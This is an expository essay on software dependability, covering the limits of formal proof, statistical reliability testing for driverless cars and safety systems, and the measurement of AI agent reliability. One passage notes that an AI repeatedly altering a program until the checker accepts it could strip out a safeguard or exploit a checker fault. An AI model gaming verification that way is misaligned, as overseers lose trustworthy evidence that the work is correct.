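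An accident at Warsaw airport in 1993 illustrates the second problem. In the simplified account given in *A Direct Path to Dependable Software* (Jackson, 2009), an Airbus A320 had software to stop the pilot from using reverse thrust in the air. The software had to disable reverse thrust unless sensors showed that the wheels were turning. The aircraft landed on a wet runway and slid along the water without its wheels turning, so the software disabled reverse thrust and the aircraft ran off the end. A proof that the software met this requirement would have been valid. Jackson recommends writing requirements about what matters, here whether the aircraft is on the ground, because people may then look harder at the assumption that turning wheels are a sign of it.

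Littlewood and Strigini thought that proofs might one day give "practically complete" assurance for small, well-understood problems, but in 1993 they knew of no examples. The proven core of CompCert is probably the closest example since then, although a compiler is not especially small.

### How software became reliable without proof

Most software, meanwhile, had become fairly dependable without proof. This puzzled C. A. R. Hoare, whose research had helped to found program verification. In the 1970s it had seemed reasonable to predict that errors would severely limit the size of programs. Hoare (1996), in *How Did Software Get So Reliable Without Proof?*, admitted that this prediction had failed. Telephone exchanges were running continuously on tens of millions of lines of code, with thousands of updates a year. He also cited an analysis of several thousand deaths linked to dependence on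 computers, which attributed only about ten to software errors.

Hoare's explanation was that programmers had adopted the habits of other engineers. Experienced colleagues reviewed each design before a project could move on. When a test failed, good managers looked for what was wrong with the way the team worked, as well as having the code repaired. Programmers also built in far more protection than they expected to need. They checked for conditions that should have been impossible, and wrote separate programs to find implausible records and reset them. In one kind of system, such checks lengthened the average time between crashes from hours to months. Hoare pointed out that losing an occasional record in this way is acceptable in a telephone exchange but not in air traffic control.

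Correcting errors as they appeared also worked better than he thought it should. He compared errors to mosquitoes, some vicious ones that bite at once and some gentle ones that hardly ever bite. People use even general-purpose programs in very repetitive ways, so the first tests and customers soon expose most of the errors that occur often. Huge numbers of rare errors remain. If programmers find 100 errors a year, each so rare that it would recur only once in 5,000 years, the code must contain roughly half a million. Fixing all 100 every year would take a thousand years to cut the error rate by a fifth, even if no fix introduced a new error.

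Hoare still gave theory some of the credit. Research on proof had led to programming languages that automatically check whether a program uses the right kind of data, and to simpler program structures that people can reason about. He thought practice lagged about 20 years behind research and considered the lag healthy.

The figure of ten deaths is uncertain. Jackson observed that no American agency was responsible for recording deaths related to software, and that perhaps only one medical-device failure in 40 was reported. The US Food and Drug Administration recorded 30,000 deaths from device failures in the 20 years before 2005, and nobody knows how many of them involved software. Hoare's account also depends on people using programs in familiar ways, whereas an attacker looks for an input that no honest customer would enter in 5,000 years and, having found it, can use it every day. Rare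 faults are therefore a much better reason to pay for proof when a system has attackers.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers now want proofs about AI systems themselves. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of approaches with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a checkable proof that the AI satisfies the specification if the world model is accurate. The paper's 17 authors include the prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

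One clear advantage of the proposal is that someone must write down the designers' assumptions about the world, which in ordinary practice stay scattered through their code or in their heads. Outsiders can then check whether the assumptions overlook something, such as the moon or a wet runway.

Critics answer that nobody can write an adequate world model for the most important tasks. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, an essay defending the approach, considers two critiques the most substantive. One is *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk by Zac Hatfield-Dodds, and the other is *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, by Andrew Dickson.

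A world model only has to include everything that could happen, not predict exactly what will. It may also include things that could not happen, in which case logicians call it a sound over-approximation. A model for a delivery robot might allow a pedestrian to move in any direction at up to three metres per second. That covers people walking but not people running, so the model is unsound. If the designers keep widening it to cover runners, cyclists and objects falling from balconies, the robot may be unable to prove that any movement is safe, and so unable to move.

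This may be feasible for a robot on a quiet pavement. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asked how anyone could do it for human psychology, since the proposal is partly meant for AI systems able to exploit the people who talk to them. Nobody knows how strongly a paragraph can affect its reader at most. The commenter also asked any supporters who would restrict such systems to verifiable tasks to estimate how much economically valuable work that would leave.

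Martinez Suñe, defending the approach, rejected the claim that it depends on guaranteeing a failure rate of zero. The safety specification can include probabilities, so that the proof establishes an upper limit on the chance of harm instead of ruling harm out. That limit is only as reliable as the world model used in the proof.

Supporters also plan to monitor the system in use for signs that the model is wrong. Another commenter on the same essay called this an excellent idea that would be pointless if the guarantee were real. This criticism seems unfair, because the guarantee holds only while the model fits, and somebody has to check that it does. But a monitor helps only if it detects the mismatch before harm is done and the system can then switch to a safe action.

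Gödel's completeness theorem guarantees that a statement can be proved from a set of axioms if it is true in every situation compatible with them. Some supporters of formal verification have drawn a stronger conclusion from the theorem, that any safety property a system really has must have a formal proof. This does not follow, because a car may be perfectly safe in the actual world while its designers' axioms also permit worlds in which it crashes. To prove the car safe, the designers would then need further true axioms about the world, which logic cannot supply.

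The two sides disagree less than their tone suggests, since critics accept that the method suits closed, well-understood domains. They doubt that it can extend to the open-ended work for which people most want advanced AI, and less than a year after the 2024 paper, its supporters had not compellingly demonstrated that it could. Several supporters had chosen to work on concepts first and wait for AI to make proofs easier to produce.

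### Proofs written by AI

The case for waiting is that a proof is one of the few things an unreliable author can safely produce, because a checking program rejects any proof that is invalid. Language models can now write many valid proofs, particularly for short programs that already have a formal specification. But savings on short programs are a poor guide to the cost of verifying an operating system, where much of the work is finding the intermediate facts that connect thousands of functions. Jones's question about equal cost also remains, because AI makes tests cheaper to write too.

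The 16 bugs that Fonseca and colleagues found give a rough idea of what developers could achieve if proofs took less work. They could verify more of the shim layer, which contained 11 of the bugs. The researchers judged that strong guarantees for the code that handles communication would have prevented about half of those 11. IronFleet, which had the least unverified code, had no shim-layer bugs.

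The two specification bugs would survive, and AI might make such bugs more dangerous. Removing IronFleet's safeguard without failing verification took a deliberate change of seven lines. An AI that keeps altering a program until the checker accepts it could make a similar change by accident. It could also stumble on a fault in the checker. Fonseca and colleagues thought such faults would matter even more if the programmer were an adversary, but an AI that makes enough attempts could exploit one without being hostile.

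AI could also help find gaps in specifications. Fonseca and colleagues built a tool that disables random pieces of a program and reports any damaged version that still passes verification. On three of IronFleet's functions, it needed an average of 18, 377 and 8,015 attempts to remove the safeguard. A language model might choose which pieces to disable more effectively, but someone would still have to decide whether users needed the lost behaviour.

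Making proofs easier to produce does even less to address false assumptions. Chapar was proved to work on a network that never loses a message, and it would have failed on one that does, no matter how easy the proof had been.

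## Statistical testing: how much failure-free running supports a claim

A few days of use on an ordinary network would probably have exposed the false assumption behind Chapar's proof, even if nobody had thought about lost messages. Statistical testing relies on the fact that realistic use can expose faults nobody anticipated. Testers draw cases at random from a system's operational profile, run the system on them, count the failures and work out which failure probabilities the count makes implausible. Buyers of safety-critical systems usually want the count to be zero, so they need to know how strongly a record without failures supports a claim of reliability.

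### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails on each trial with probability p, and the outcome of one trial has no bearing on the next. Its chance of getting through n trials without a failure is then

(1 − p)^n.

A system that fails on average once in 1,000 trials has a 5 per cent chance of completing 3,000 trials without a failure. A tester who sees 3,000 successes in a row can therefore claim, with 95 per cent confidence, that the failure probability is below 0.001.

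To find the number of trials for any other claim, set (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and take logarithms, which gives n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p). The numerator is very close to −3, and for small p the denominator is very close to −p. So

n ≈ 3/p.

Showing with 95 per cent confidence that the probability of failure per trial, p, is below 0.001 takes 2,995 independent trials without a failure. The number needed is approximately 3/p, so showing that the probability is ten times lower takes about ten times as many trials. Raising the confidence to 99 per cent takes only about half as many again, because the 3 becomes 4.6.

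The rule assumes that no failure occurs. A test plan that allows one failure needs about 4,700 trials to support the same claim. The tester has to choose the plan in advance, because extending the test after each failure gives an unreliable system extra chances to pass.

"95 per cent confidence" means that a system that did not satisfy the claim would have had at most a 5 per cent chance of passing the test. It does not mean that the claim has a 95 per cent chance of being true. Suppose a laboratory tests 100 designs, of which ten never fail and 90 fail on average once in 1,000 trials. All ten good designs will pass 3,000 trials, and so will four or five of the bad ones. Nearly a third of the designs that pass are therefore bad, even though the test was sound, because most of the designs tested were bad.

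### 275 million miles

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, applies this calculation to driverless cars. American drivers had 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles in 2013. If each mile counts as a trial, p is 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ and 3/p is about 275 million miles. A company whose cars drove that far without a death could claim, with 95 per cent confidence, that their fatality rate was no higher than that of human drivers. A hundred cars averaging 25 miles per hour, day and night, would need about twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

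A car that was 20 per cent safer than human drivers would have only a 9 per cent chance of covering 275 million miles without a death. To demonstrate such a modest improvement, the company would have to accept some deaths during testing and show that there were fewer than human drivers would have caused. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, cite RAND's estimate that demonstrating a 20 per cent improvement would take about 5 billion miles. Over that distance, human drivers would cause about 54 deaths on average and the cars about 43, a difference just large enough that chance would seldom produce it.

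Kalra and Paddock found that some claims about the safety of self-driving cars would take hundreds of billions of miles of driving to support. The fleets of the time would have needed tens or even hundreds of years to drive the distances involved, although fleets have since grown a great deal. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not show that the cars were safe before they went on sale.

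### Even odds of lasting as long again

Littlewood and Strigini preferred a Bayesian calculation because it gives the probability of what users care about, such as the system surviving another year. The assessor starts with a prior distribution, which is her judgment of how likely each possible failure rate is. She multiplies each probability by the chance of the observed test results at that rate, then rescales the products to add up to one.

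To represent an assessor with no prior knowledge, Littlewood and Strigini gave every failure rate λ the same weight. A system with rate λ survives a test of length t₀ with probability e^(−λt₀), so after a clean test the weight on each rate is proportional to that number. Averaging the chance of surviving a further time t over all the rates gives

P(survives a further t) = t₀/(t₀ + t).

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the system has a 91 per cent chance of running for another 100 hours, a 50 per cent chance of another 1,000, and a 10 per cent chance of another 9,000. The odds of lasting as long again are only even, so an assessor who wanted even odds of a billion hours without failure would first have to watch the system run for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years.

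Littlewood and Strigini admitted that their ignorant assessor was rather unrealistic. Giving every failure rate equal weight favours high rates, because there are so many of them, and a real assessor knows something about how engineers built the system. They asked what an assessor would have to believe before a failure-free test of 1,000 hours to conclude afterwards that the system had a 50 per cent chance of running for a million hours without failure. In one of their solutions, she must already give it a 46 per cent chance before the test, which then raises her estimate by four percentage points.

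She might justify such a belief by pointing to the method the engineers used. Suppose the same method has produced a sufficiently reliable system in each of n earlier projects. If she began with no view about the method, her probability that it will succeed next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Five successes out of five give only 6/7, or 86 per cent. Littlewood and Strigini thought even this was optimistic, because the new project may differ from the old ones in important ways, and few organisations had measured whether their earlier systems were as reliable as intended.

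### Diminishing returns from debugging

Testers usually repair a system when it fails, so testing can improve the system as well as provide data. Littlewood and Strigini applied a statistical model to the failures of a command and control system during testing, to estimate the mean time to the next failure as repairs went on.

| Failures so far | Total running time | Estimated mean time to next failure | Running time divided by mean time |
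|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 6,380 | 288.8 | 22.1 |
| 70 | 16,186 | 437.5 | 37.0 |
| 100 | 42,015 | 776.3 | 54.1 |
| 130 | 74,364 | 1,054.1 | 70.1 |

Between the 40th failure and the 130th, the total running time grew almost twelvefold, while the mean time to failure grew less than fourfold. The total running time was 22 times the mean time to failure at the 40th failure and 70 times at the 130th.

Hoare's comparison of errors to mosquitoes explains why. Once testers have removed the faults that cause frequent failures, they wait longer for each new failure, and the fault they repair was doing little harm. This evidence comes from one system and one model, but Littlewood and Strigini had consistently seen the same pattern in their own work.

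Butler and Finelli reached a similar conclusion at NASA, also in 1993, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a flight-control system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Testers running a single copy would expect to wait more than a million years for its first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, they would still expect to wait 114 years.

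Butler and Finelli then asked whether debugging could shorten the testing time. They took published data on six experimental programs and assumed that each repair would keep reducing the failure probability by the same factor. On this assumption, one program, with a factor of about four, would reach the target after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years.

### Three programs and a vote

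Engineers guard against hardware failures by installing several copies of a component. Copies of a program all share the same faults, so some engineers have different teams write separate versions and use the output that most versions agree on. With three versions, the system fails only if at least two are wrong on the same input.

Moderate testing of each version can prove extreme reliability only if the versions fail independently. If they do, and each fails once in a million runs, the chance that two fail together is about three in a million million. At one run per second, the system would fail about once in 100 million hours. Without independence, Butler and Finelli calculated, the chance of failure in an hour could be anything from zero to about one in 100.

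John Knight and Nancy Leveson had programmers write 27 versions of one program, then ran each version on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini explained that some inputs are harder than others. If one version fails on an input, that input is probably a hard one, so another version is more likely to fail on it too.

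An experiment can reveal such dependence only when it is fairly strong. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and two of them fail together once in ten million hours. A century of testing would most likely show no joint failure. Someone who took this as evidence of independence would overstate the system's reliability by a factor of more than 300. Butler and Finelli concluded that engineers had to either accept weaker requirements or give up establishing reliability by experiment, and found neither option appealing.

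Their conclusion does not apply to systems that seldom have to act and that engineers can test quickly. If a system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing would cover the same target. A nuclear reactor's emergency shutdown system is fairly close to this case. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, report that at Sizewell B, a British power station, the software-based protection system had a target of one failure in 1,000 demands and a hardwired backup one in 10,000. By the rule above, 99 per cent confidence that the systems meet those targets takes about 4,600 and 46,000 simulated demands respectively, which is practicable.

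### Conservative Bayesian inference

RAND's calculation assumes that nothing is known about a driverless car except how far it has travelled. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a system safety mailing list, a co-author of a later reply objected that nobody would develop a vehicle without taking many precautions first. On this view, the more realistic question is how much the driving adds to the claims one could already make before it.

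Bayesian inference can answer that question, but in its usual form it needs a probability for every possible failure rate, and no assessor has evidence that detailed. Analysts often choose a mathematically convenient curve for these probabilities, which introduces assumptions that nobody believes. This does little harm when there are plenty of failures to correct it, but with no failures, the shape of the curve may largely determine the answer.

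Conservative Bayesian inference requires the assessor to state only what she can defend. In Zhao and colleagues' study, she gives three numbers: the death rate the developers aimed for (the engineering goal, ε), her confidence before road testing that the car meets this goal (θ), and the lowest death rate any car could have (the floor), which is above zero because a tyre can burst however good the software is. The main example sets the goal at a hundredth of the human rate and the floor at one death in 10¹⁵ miles.

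Infinitely many prior distributions fit these statements. The method finds the one that gives the least confidence in the claim after the test. For a test without deaths, we can work out roughly where that distribution lies. Suppose θ is 90 per cent and the claim is that the car's death rate is no higher than p, the human rate.

The assessor has 90 per cent of her belief to place somewhere between the floor and ε. Clean miles support the lowest rates most strongly, so the least favourable place is at ε itself. She must put the other 10 per cent above ε. If she put it between ε and p, it would count in favour of the claim. If she put it far above p, a few million clean miles would rule it out. The least favourable place is just above p, where the car narrowly fails the claim and has the best chance of surviving the test anyway. After n miles without a death, her confidence in the claim is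 at least

θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n].

With a prior confidence of 95 per cent, the required distance is 69 million miles, compared with RAND's 275 million. With a prior confidence of 10 per cent, it rises to 476 million. At 50 per cent it is 273 million, almost the same as RAND's figure, although the two kinds of confidence have different meanings.

Most of the assessor's confidence comes from her strong prior. She begins with odds of nine to one that the car meets its goal, and 95 per cent confidence is odds of 19 to one, so 69 million miles of driving only about double her odds. Before the car has driven a mile on a public road, she must be 90 per cent sure that it is 100 times as safe as a human driver. Zhao and colleagues suggest that she could get this confidence from a separate safety system that stops the car, because such a system may be simple enough to verify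 by ordinary methods. Although stopping a car is fairly simple, the system must recognise danger to know when to stop, and recognising danger is a large part of what makes driving open-ended.

The method is more useful for modest claims. If the assessor is 90 per cent confident that a system fails no more than once in 10,000 trials, the same formula gives about 830 trials, instead of 3,000, to support the claim that it fails less than once in 1,000. However, no amount of testing will support a claim stronger than one failure in 10,000, because she has given no reason to believe the system is more reliable than that.

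Conservative inference requires far more miles once a failure has occurred. To claim a death rate of 4.12 × 10⁻⁹ per mile after one death, the assessor needs 3.9 billion miles, while a standard Bayesian calculation that starts with equal weight on every rate requires 1.15 billion. The floor is now the least favourable place for her 90 per cent, because a car that kills once in 10¹⁵ miles would almost certainly not have had a death in that distance. The floor had no effect on the result for a clean record, but raising it to one death in 10¹² miles would now reduce the requirement to about 2.2 billion. An assessor who expects failures should therefore choose the floor as carefully as the goal.

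The least favourable prior also depends on the question the assessor asks. The prior that minimises confidence that the death rate is below a given limit differs from the one that maximises the expected death rate. Zhao and colleagues show that using either prior for the other question gives answers that are too optimistic, even though the assessor thinks she is being cautious.

### Tests that leave something out

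All these calculations assume that the test cases represent real use. If the tests leave out some situations altogether, they provide no evidence about them. Let u be the share of real use that the tests omit. If testing shows that the failure probability in the remaining situations is at most p, then over all uses it is at most

(1 − u)p + u.

Suppose the situations omitted from testing make up one demand in 1,000. After 3,000 clean tests, the tester can claim that the failure probability is at most about 0.002. Even after a million clean tests, she cannot claim that it is below 0.001, because the system might fail every time in the omitted situations.

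In a closed task she may be able to work out u, but in an open-ended domain she can only estimate it. Tests on public roads sometimes include obstacles that nobody planned for, such as a mattress, but a summer of testing in Arizona reveals little about how a car copes with ice.

### Trials that depend on one another

The rule of three raises the chance of passing one trial to the nth power, which is valid only if the trials are independent. But failures often cluster, and Salako and Zhao (2022) collect several reasons in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*. A car may make a series of mistakes after a sudden change in driving conditions. A program's first failure may corrupt its stored data and so cause more failures. Successive inputs also tend to be similar, so a system that receives an input it cannot handle may receive more like it for a while.

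Suppose a system fails once in 1,000 trials overall, but the probability that one failure is followed by another is 0.9. Its failures then come in runs of ten on average, so a run starts only about once in 10,000 trials. The system has a 74 per cent chance of passing 3,000 trials, compared with 5 per cent if its failures were independent. A tester would need about 30,000 trials to reduce that chance to 5 per cent.

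In the extreme case, r is 1 and every trial has the same outcome as the first, so further testing provides no new information. Salako and Zhao point out that a system that fails more often than its target of one in 10,000 may then have a probability of up to 0.9999 of passing any number of tests.

An assessor is seldom sure whether trials are independent, so Salako and Zhao let her state how much she doubts it. In their examples, she sees a 5 per cent chance that trials tend to repeat the last outcome and a 5 per cent chance that they tend to reverse it. They calculate the least confidence she could have that the system meets a target of one failure in 10,000 trials. As failure-free trials accumulate, this confidence at first rises almost as fast as it would if she had no doubts. Then it rises more slowly, reaches a peak and falls towards zero, even though the system has never failed. Any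 doubt about repetition, however small, eventually causes this fall, while the doubt about reversal makes no noticeable difference.

A simplified example shows why. Suppose an assessor considers three hypotheses about a system. She gives a 90 per cent probability to the system being good, with an independent 1 in 100,000 chance of failure on each trial. She gives 9 per cent to it being bad, with an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of failure on each trial. She gives the last 1 per cent to it being equally bad but tested so that every trial repeats the first.

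After 5,000 clean trials she has practically ruled out the independent bad system, and her confidence in the good one has reached almost 99 per cent. After 500,000 clean trials that confidence has fallen to 38 per cent, because even the good system should have failed about five times by then. A fault in the test is now a better explanation for the clean record.

Her confidence need not fall if she has reason to think that the system may contain no faults at all. Suppose she assigns ten of her 90 percentage points to the possibility that the system never fails. Her confidence that the system is good after 500,000 clean trials is then about 91 per cent. Salako and Zhao report preliminary results that suggest the same effect. A proof can help because it gives her some reason to believe that the program is free of faults, which no finite number of successful trials could establish.

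Salako and Zhao's other paper extends the method to tests in which some failures occur. In some cases, a system that has failed a few times deserves more confidence than one that has never failed, because a few isolated failures are evidence that failures do not occur in long runs. They also show that the test can produce failures and that the testers can notice them.

### New versions and new cities

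A test supports a claim about the software version tested, in the place where it was tested. Driverless cars receive frequent software updates and move to new cities, so their makers usually want to use evidence from one version or city for another.

Zhao and colleagues calculated how much of the evidence still counts after such a move. Suppose a car has driven 69 million miles in one city without a death, enough for the claim above. If the assessor is certain that the car will be at least as safe in a second city, it needs no more testing there. If she is 99 per cent certain, it needs another 19 million miles without a death in the second city. If she is only 80 per cent certain, it needs 170 million, more than twice as many as in the first.

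The last figure is so high because her strong prior belief was about the car in the first city. For the second city, she has only the comparison between the two. She could start there with a new prior belief that the car met its goal if she had independent grounds for it, but she would have to defend those grounds.

The same numbers apply to a new version of the software, so one per cent doubt about an update would require 19 million miles of failure-free driving. A long trend of improvement does not remove the doubt, because any one update may make the car worse, and a forecast based on the trend will not reflect this until the car next fails.

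### The judge of failures

A person or program, called the test oracle, must also decide whether each trial succeeded. If the oracle misses half of all failures at random, the tester can compensate by running twice as many trials. But if it always misses one kind of failure, no number of trials will reveal that kind.

This problem matters more now that computing is cheaper. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) revisited their earlier paper and noted that engineers could now run very long tests on emulators, programs that imitate the system's hardware. The number of trials was then less of a limit than doubt about the equipment that ran the tests and the oracle that judged them. Other writers had credited them with a fixed limit on what testing could show, but they denied having set one. The limit depends on the system, the budget and what engineers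 already know about similar systems.

On the road, the oracle is often a human safety driver, who takes over when the car seems about to do something dangerous. Engineers call this a disengagement. Zhao and colleagues advise against measuring safety by counting disengagements, although they are far more common than deaths. Drivers sometimes take over when there is no danger and sometimes miss danger that happens to pass without harm. As the car improves, its driver may also trust it more and watch it less closely, which may be part of the reason disengagements fall.

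### Simulating rare events

Simulation is one way to make up for the shortage of miles. By 2020 the driverless-car company Waymo had driven more than 20 million miles on public roads and over 10 billion in simulation, according to Zhao and colleagues. If simulated miles were as good as real ones, Waymo would already have driven more than 36 times the distance in RAND's calculation.

Rare-event simulation concentrates on dangerous trips, which ordinary simulation seldom produces, and adjusts the results for their overrepresentation. In one technique, importance sampling, testers make a dangerous event more common in the simulator than in reality and give each resulting failure less weight.

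Suppose a child runs into the road on one trip in 100,000. Testers could program the simulator to make this happen on every second trip, which is 50,000 times as often, and count each collision as one 50,000th of a collision. If 10,000 simulated trips produce 100 collisions, the estimate is one collision in five million trips. Ordinary simulation would take about five million trips to produce one collision.

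Another technique, splitting, divides the path to an accident into stages. The simulator runs until some trips reach the first stage, then continues from copies of those trips. If an accident is six stages away and a trip has a one-in-ten chance of reaching each stage from the one before, the accident's probability is one in a million. Under ideal conditions, 1,000 runs at each stage would estimate this probability to within about 25% of its true value. Ordinary simulation would need about 19 million runs for the same accuracy.

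Both techniques estimate how often the system fails in the simulator. The figure of one child in 100,000 trips has to come from observations of real streets. If the true figure is one in 20,000, collisions will be five times as frequent as estimated. The simulated camera may also produce clearer images at dusk than the real one. Extra runs will make the estimate more precise without correcting either mistake, which may give testers more confidence in a wrong number.

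Making chosen dangers more common also doesn't test for dangers that the testers never thought to include, like the moon at Thule. The runs may then give very similar results while missing part of the risk.

Testers can compare the simulator with the road on common events, such as hard braking, but agreement on these is weak evidence about rare ones. Butler and Finelli made the same point about statistical models of software, which may be accurate at the failure rates researchers can measure and wrong at much lower ones. By the rule of three, directly checking the estimate of one collision in five million trips would take 15 million real trips without a collision.

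## Experiments on AI agents: repeated runs and altered conditions

An AI agent is a language model that acts through software tools. It may search the web, run code or change a customer's booking, choosing each step based on the last. Testers can't easily draw random cases from an agent's operational profile, because people may send it any instruction and it may open any web page. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) describe two more obstacles to estimating a failure rate. An agent can reach the right result in an unsafe way, so it is unclear what counts as a failure. The software and data around it also keep changing, so nobody can state its operating conditions. The researchers therefore gave agents the same tasks several times, altered the conditions slightly and measured how much the results changed.

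### What average accuracy hides

Developers usually test an agent on a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with an agreed scoring method) and report its accuracy (the share of tasks it completes). Two agents with an accuracy of 75 per cent can be very different to work with. One might complete each task three times out of four, while the other might always complete half of the tasks and have even odds on the rest.

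The measure pass^k is the share of tasks on which an agent would succeed in all of k attempts. If the agent succeeds on task t with probability pₜ, and its attempts are independent, pass^k is the average of pₜ^k over all the tasks. It can distinguish between two agents that both have an average success rate of 75 per cent. An agent with a 75 per cent chance of success on every task has a pass^4 of 0.75⁴, or 32 per cent. An agent that always succeeds on half the tasks and has a 50 per cent chance on each of the others has a pass^4 equal to the average of 1 and 0.5⁴, or 53 per cent.

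Developers often report a more flattering measure, pass@k, which requires only one success in k attempts.

| How the agent's failures fall | Accuracy | pass^4 | pass@4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same odds on every task | 75% | 32% | 99.6% |
| Certain on half the tasks, even odds on the rest | 75% | 53% | 97% |
| Certain on three-quarters, never succeeds on the rest | 75% | 75% | 75% |

The two measures rank the agents in opposite orders. A mathematician who wants a formal proof can use pass@k, because a proof checker will reject the failed attempts. An airline whose agent issues refunds needs pass^k, because every attempt takes effect.

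Raising an agent's average accuracy to the power k gives pass^k, the chance that it succeeds in all of k runs, only if it is equally likely to succeed on every task. Testers therefore have to repeat individual tasks. If an agent succeeds in four runs of a task out of five, there are five ways to choose four of those runs, and only one leaves out the failure. The estimate of pass^4 for that task is therefore 20 per cent, whereas raising 0.8 to the fourth power would give 41 per cent.

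An agent that always fails the same tasks is also easier to manage, because its owner can identify those tasks and give them to a person. In Princeton's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), members of the same research group urged NIST to make repeated runs a basic requirement in its benchmarking guidance. The draft had presented the number of runs mainly as a matter of cost.

### Twelve measures

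Rabanser and colleagues looked at what engineers in aviation, nuclear power, car-making and industrial process control assess besides average performance. They found four recurring concerns and devised measures of each for AI agents: consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. Predictability is whether an agent's stated confidence shows when it is likely to fail. Safety here covers only how often an agent breaks the rules of its job and how serious the consequences are.

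| Dimension | Measure | How to compute it (1 is best) |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Average over tasks of (2p̂ − 1)², where p̂ is the share of runs that succeed |
| | Mix of actions | 1 minus the average difference (Jensen–Shannon divergence) between two runs' proportions of each type of action |
| | Order of actions | 1 minus the average number of edits that turn one run's list of actions into another's, divided by the length of the longer list |
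| | Resources | e^(−v), where v is the average relative spread in cost, time and other resources between runs |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy when tools fail, divided by normal accuracy, with a maximum of 1 |
| | Environment | The same ratio when data formats and tool interfaces change |
| | Prompts | The same ratio when the instructions use different words |
| Predictability | Calibration | 1 minus the average gap between stated confidence and actual success rate, over groups of tasks with similar confidence |
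| | Discrimination | Share of all pairs of one success and one failure in which the success had the higher confidence |
| | Brier score | 1 minus the average squared difference between confidence and outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure) |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks with no broken rule |
| | Harm | 1 minus the average severity of the worst violation, over tasks with a violation |

Outcome consistency is 1 if every run of a task ends the same way and 0 if successes and failures split evenly. The preprint used a different, mistaken formula. With five runs per task, it overestimated the spread of results by a quarter, so it gave zero to any task on which even one run differed from the others. Several readers independently noticed the mistake, and the group corrected it. The range of 30 to 75 per cent that Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan gave for this measure in *New Paper* is therefore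 out of date.

Even the corrected formula gives erratic agents slightly too high a score. Five runs can never split evenly between success and failure, and an agent with a 50% chance of success on every task would score 0.2 on average instead of zero.

The order of actions matters even when the result is right. An agent that processes purchases may usually check the stock before charging the customer's card but sometimes charge the card first. If the agent is interrupted between the two steps, charging first can leave the customer paying for goods that the shop doesn't have.

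An agent can also have good calibration but poor discrimination, or the reverse. An agent that succeeds on 70 tasks out of 100 and reports 70 per cent confidence every time is perfectly calibrated, but its reports don't help anyone decide which 30 results to redo. An agent that always overstates its confidence may still be useful if it is more confident when it is right, since its owner can have someone check the half of the results with the lowest reported confidence.

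A violation scores 0.25 for harm if its severity is low, 0.5 if it is medium and 1 if it is high. The overall risk is the share of tasks with a violation multiplied by the average severity of the violations. An agent that breaks a rule in 2 per cent of its tasks, with an average severity of 0.25, has a risk of 0.005.

### The experiment

The study used two benchmarks, GAIA and the airline part of τ-bench. It took 165 questions from GAIA, which people find fairly simple but which may take an agent six or more steps of browsing, calculation and reading files. Each question has a short factual answer. In the τ-bench tasks, the agent works for an airline and talks to a simulated customer. It succeeds if the airline's database ends up in the expected state. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26.

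The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. Each agent attempted each task five times. Where possible, the researchers set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, to zero. Results still varied, because small differences in how busy servers carry out arithmetic can change a single word, which can change the steps the agent takes afterwards.

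The researchers tested robustness to wording by having a language model rewrite each task in five ways that imitate real users, with typing errors, abbreviations and sentence fragments. They tested robustness to changes in the environment by altering details such as the name of a data field or the airline system's time format, from "14:00:00" to "2:00 PM". After each task they asked the agent for its confidence from 0 to 100. Another language model, GPT-4o, read the records of the runs and graded violations.

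The fault tests were fairly mild. The researchers' program made 20 per cent of tool calls fail, with errors such as timeouts and refused connections. But in the published outline of the program, it retries each failed call up to three times, with a 30, then 50, then 70 per cent chance of recovery. On those figures, only about 2 per cent of calls would leave the agent with an error to handle.

### Accuracy and reliability

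In the latest scores on Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, accuracy ranges from 16.7 to 80.0 per cent across the 15 agents. Overall reliability, the average of consistency, robustness and predictability, ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87.

| Measure | Lowest of 15 agents | Highest | Most accurate agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome consistency | 0.55 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| Mix of actions | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.79 |
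| Order of actions | 0.58 | 0.78 | 0.63 |
| Robustness to faults | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Robustness to wording | 0.76 | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| Calibration | 0.36 | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| Discrimination | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.54 |
| Compliance | 0.67 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The clearest problem is discrimination, which is how well an agent's stated confidence separates the tasks it completes from the ones it fails. The most accurate agent completes four tasks in five but scores only 0.54 on discrimination, where random confidence would score 0.5. Newer models estimate their overall success rate better than older ones do. They are also better at identifying their failures on τ-bench, but on GAIA some recent models are worse at this than older ones.

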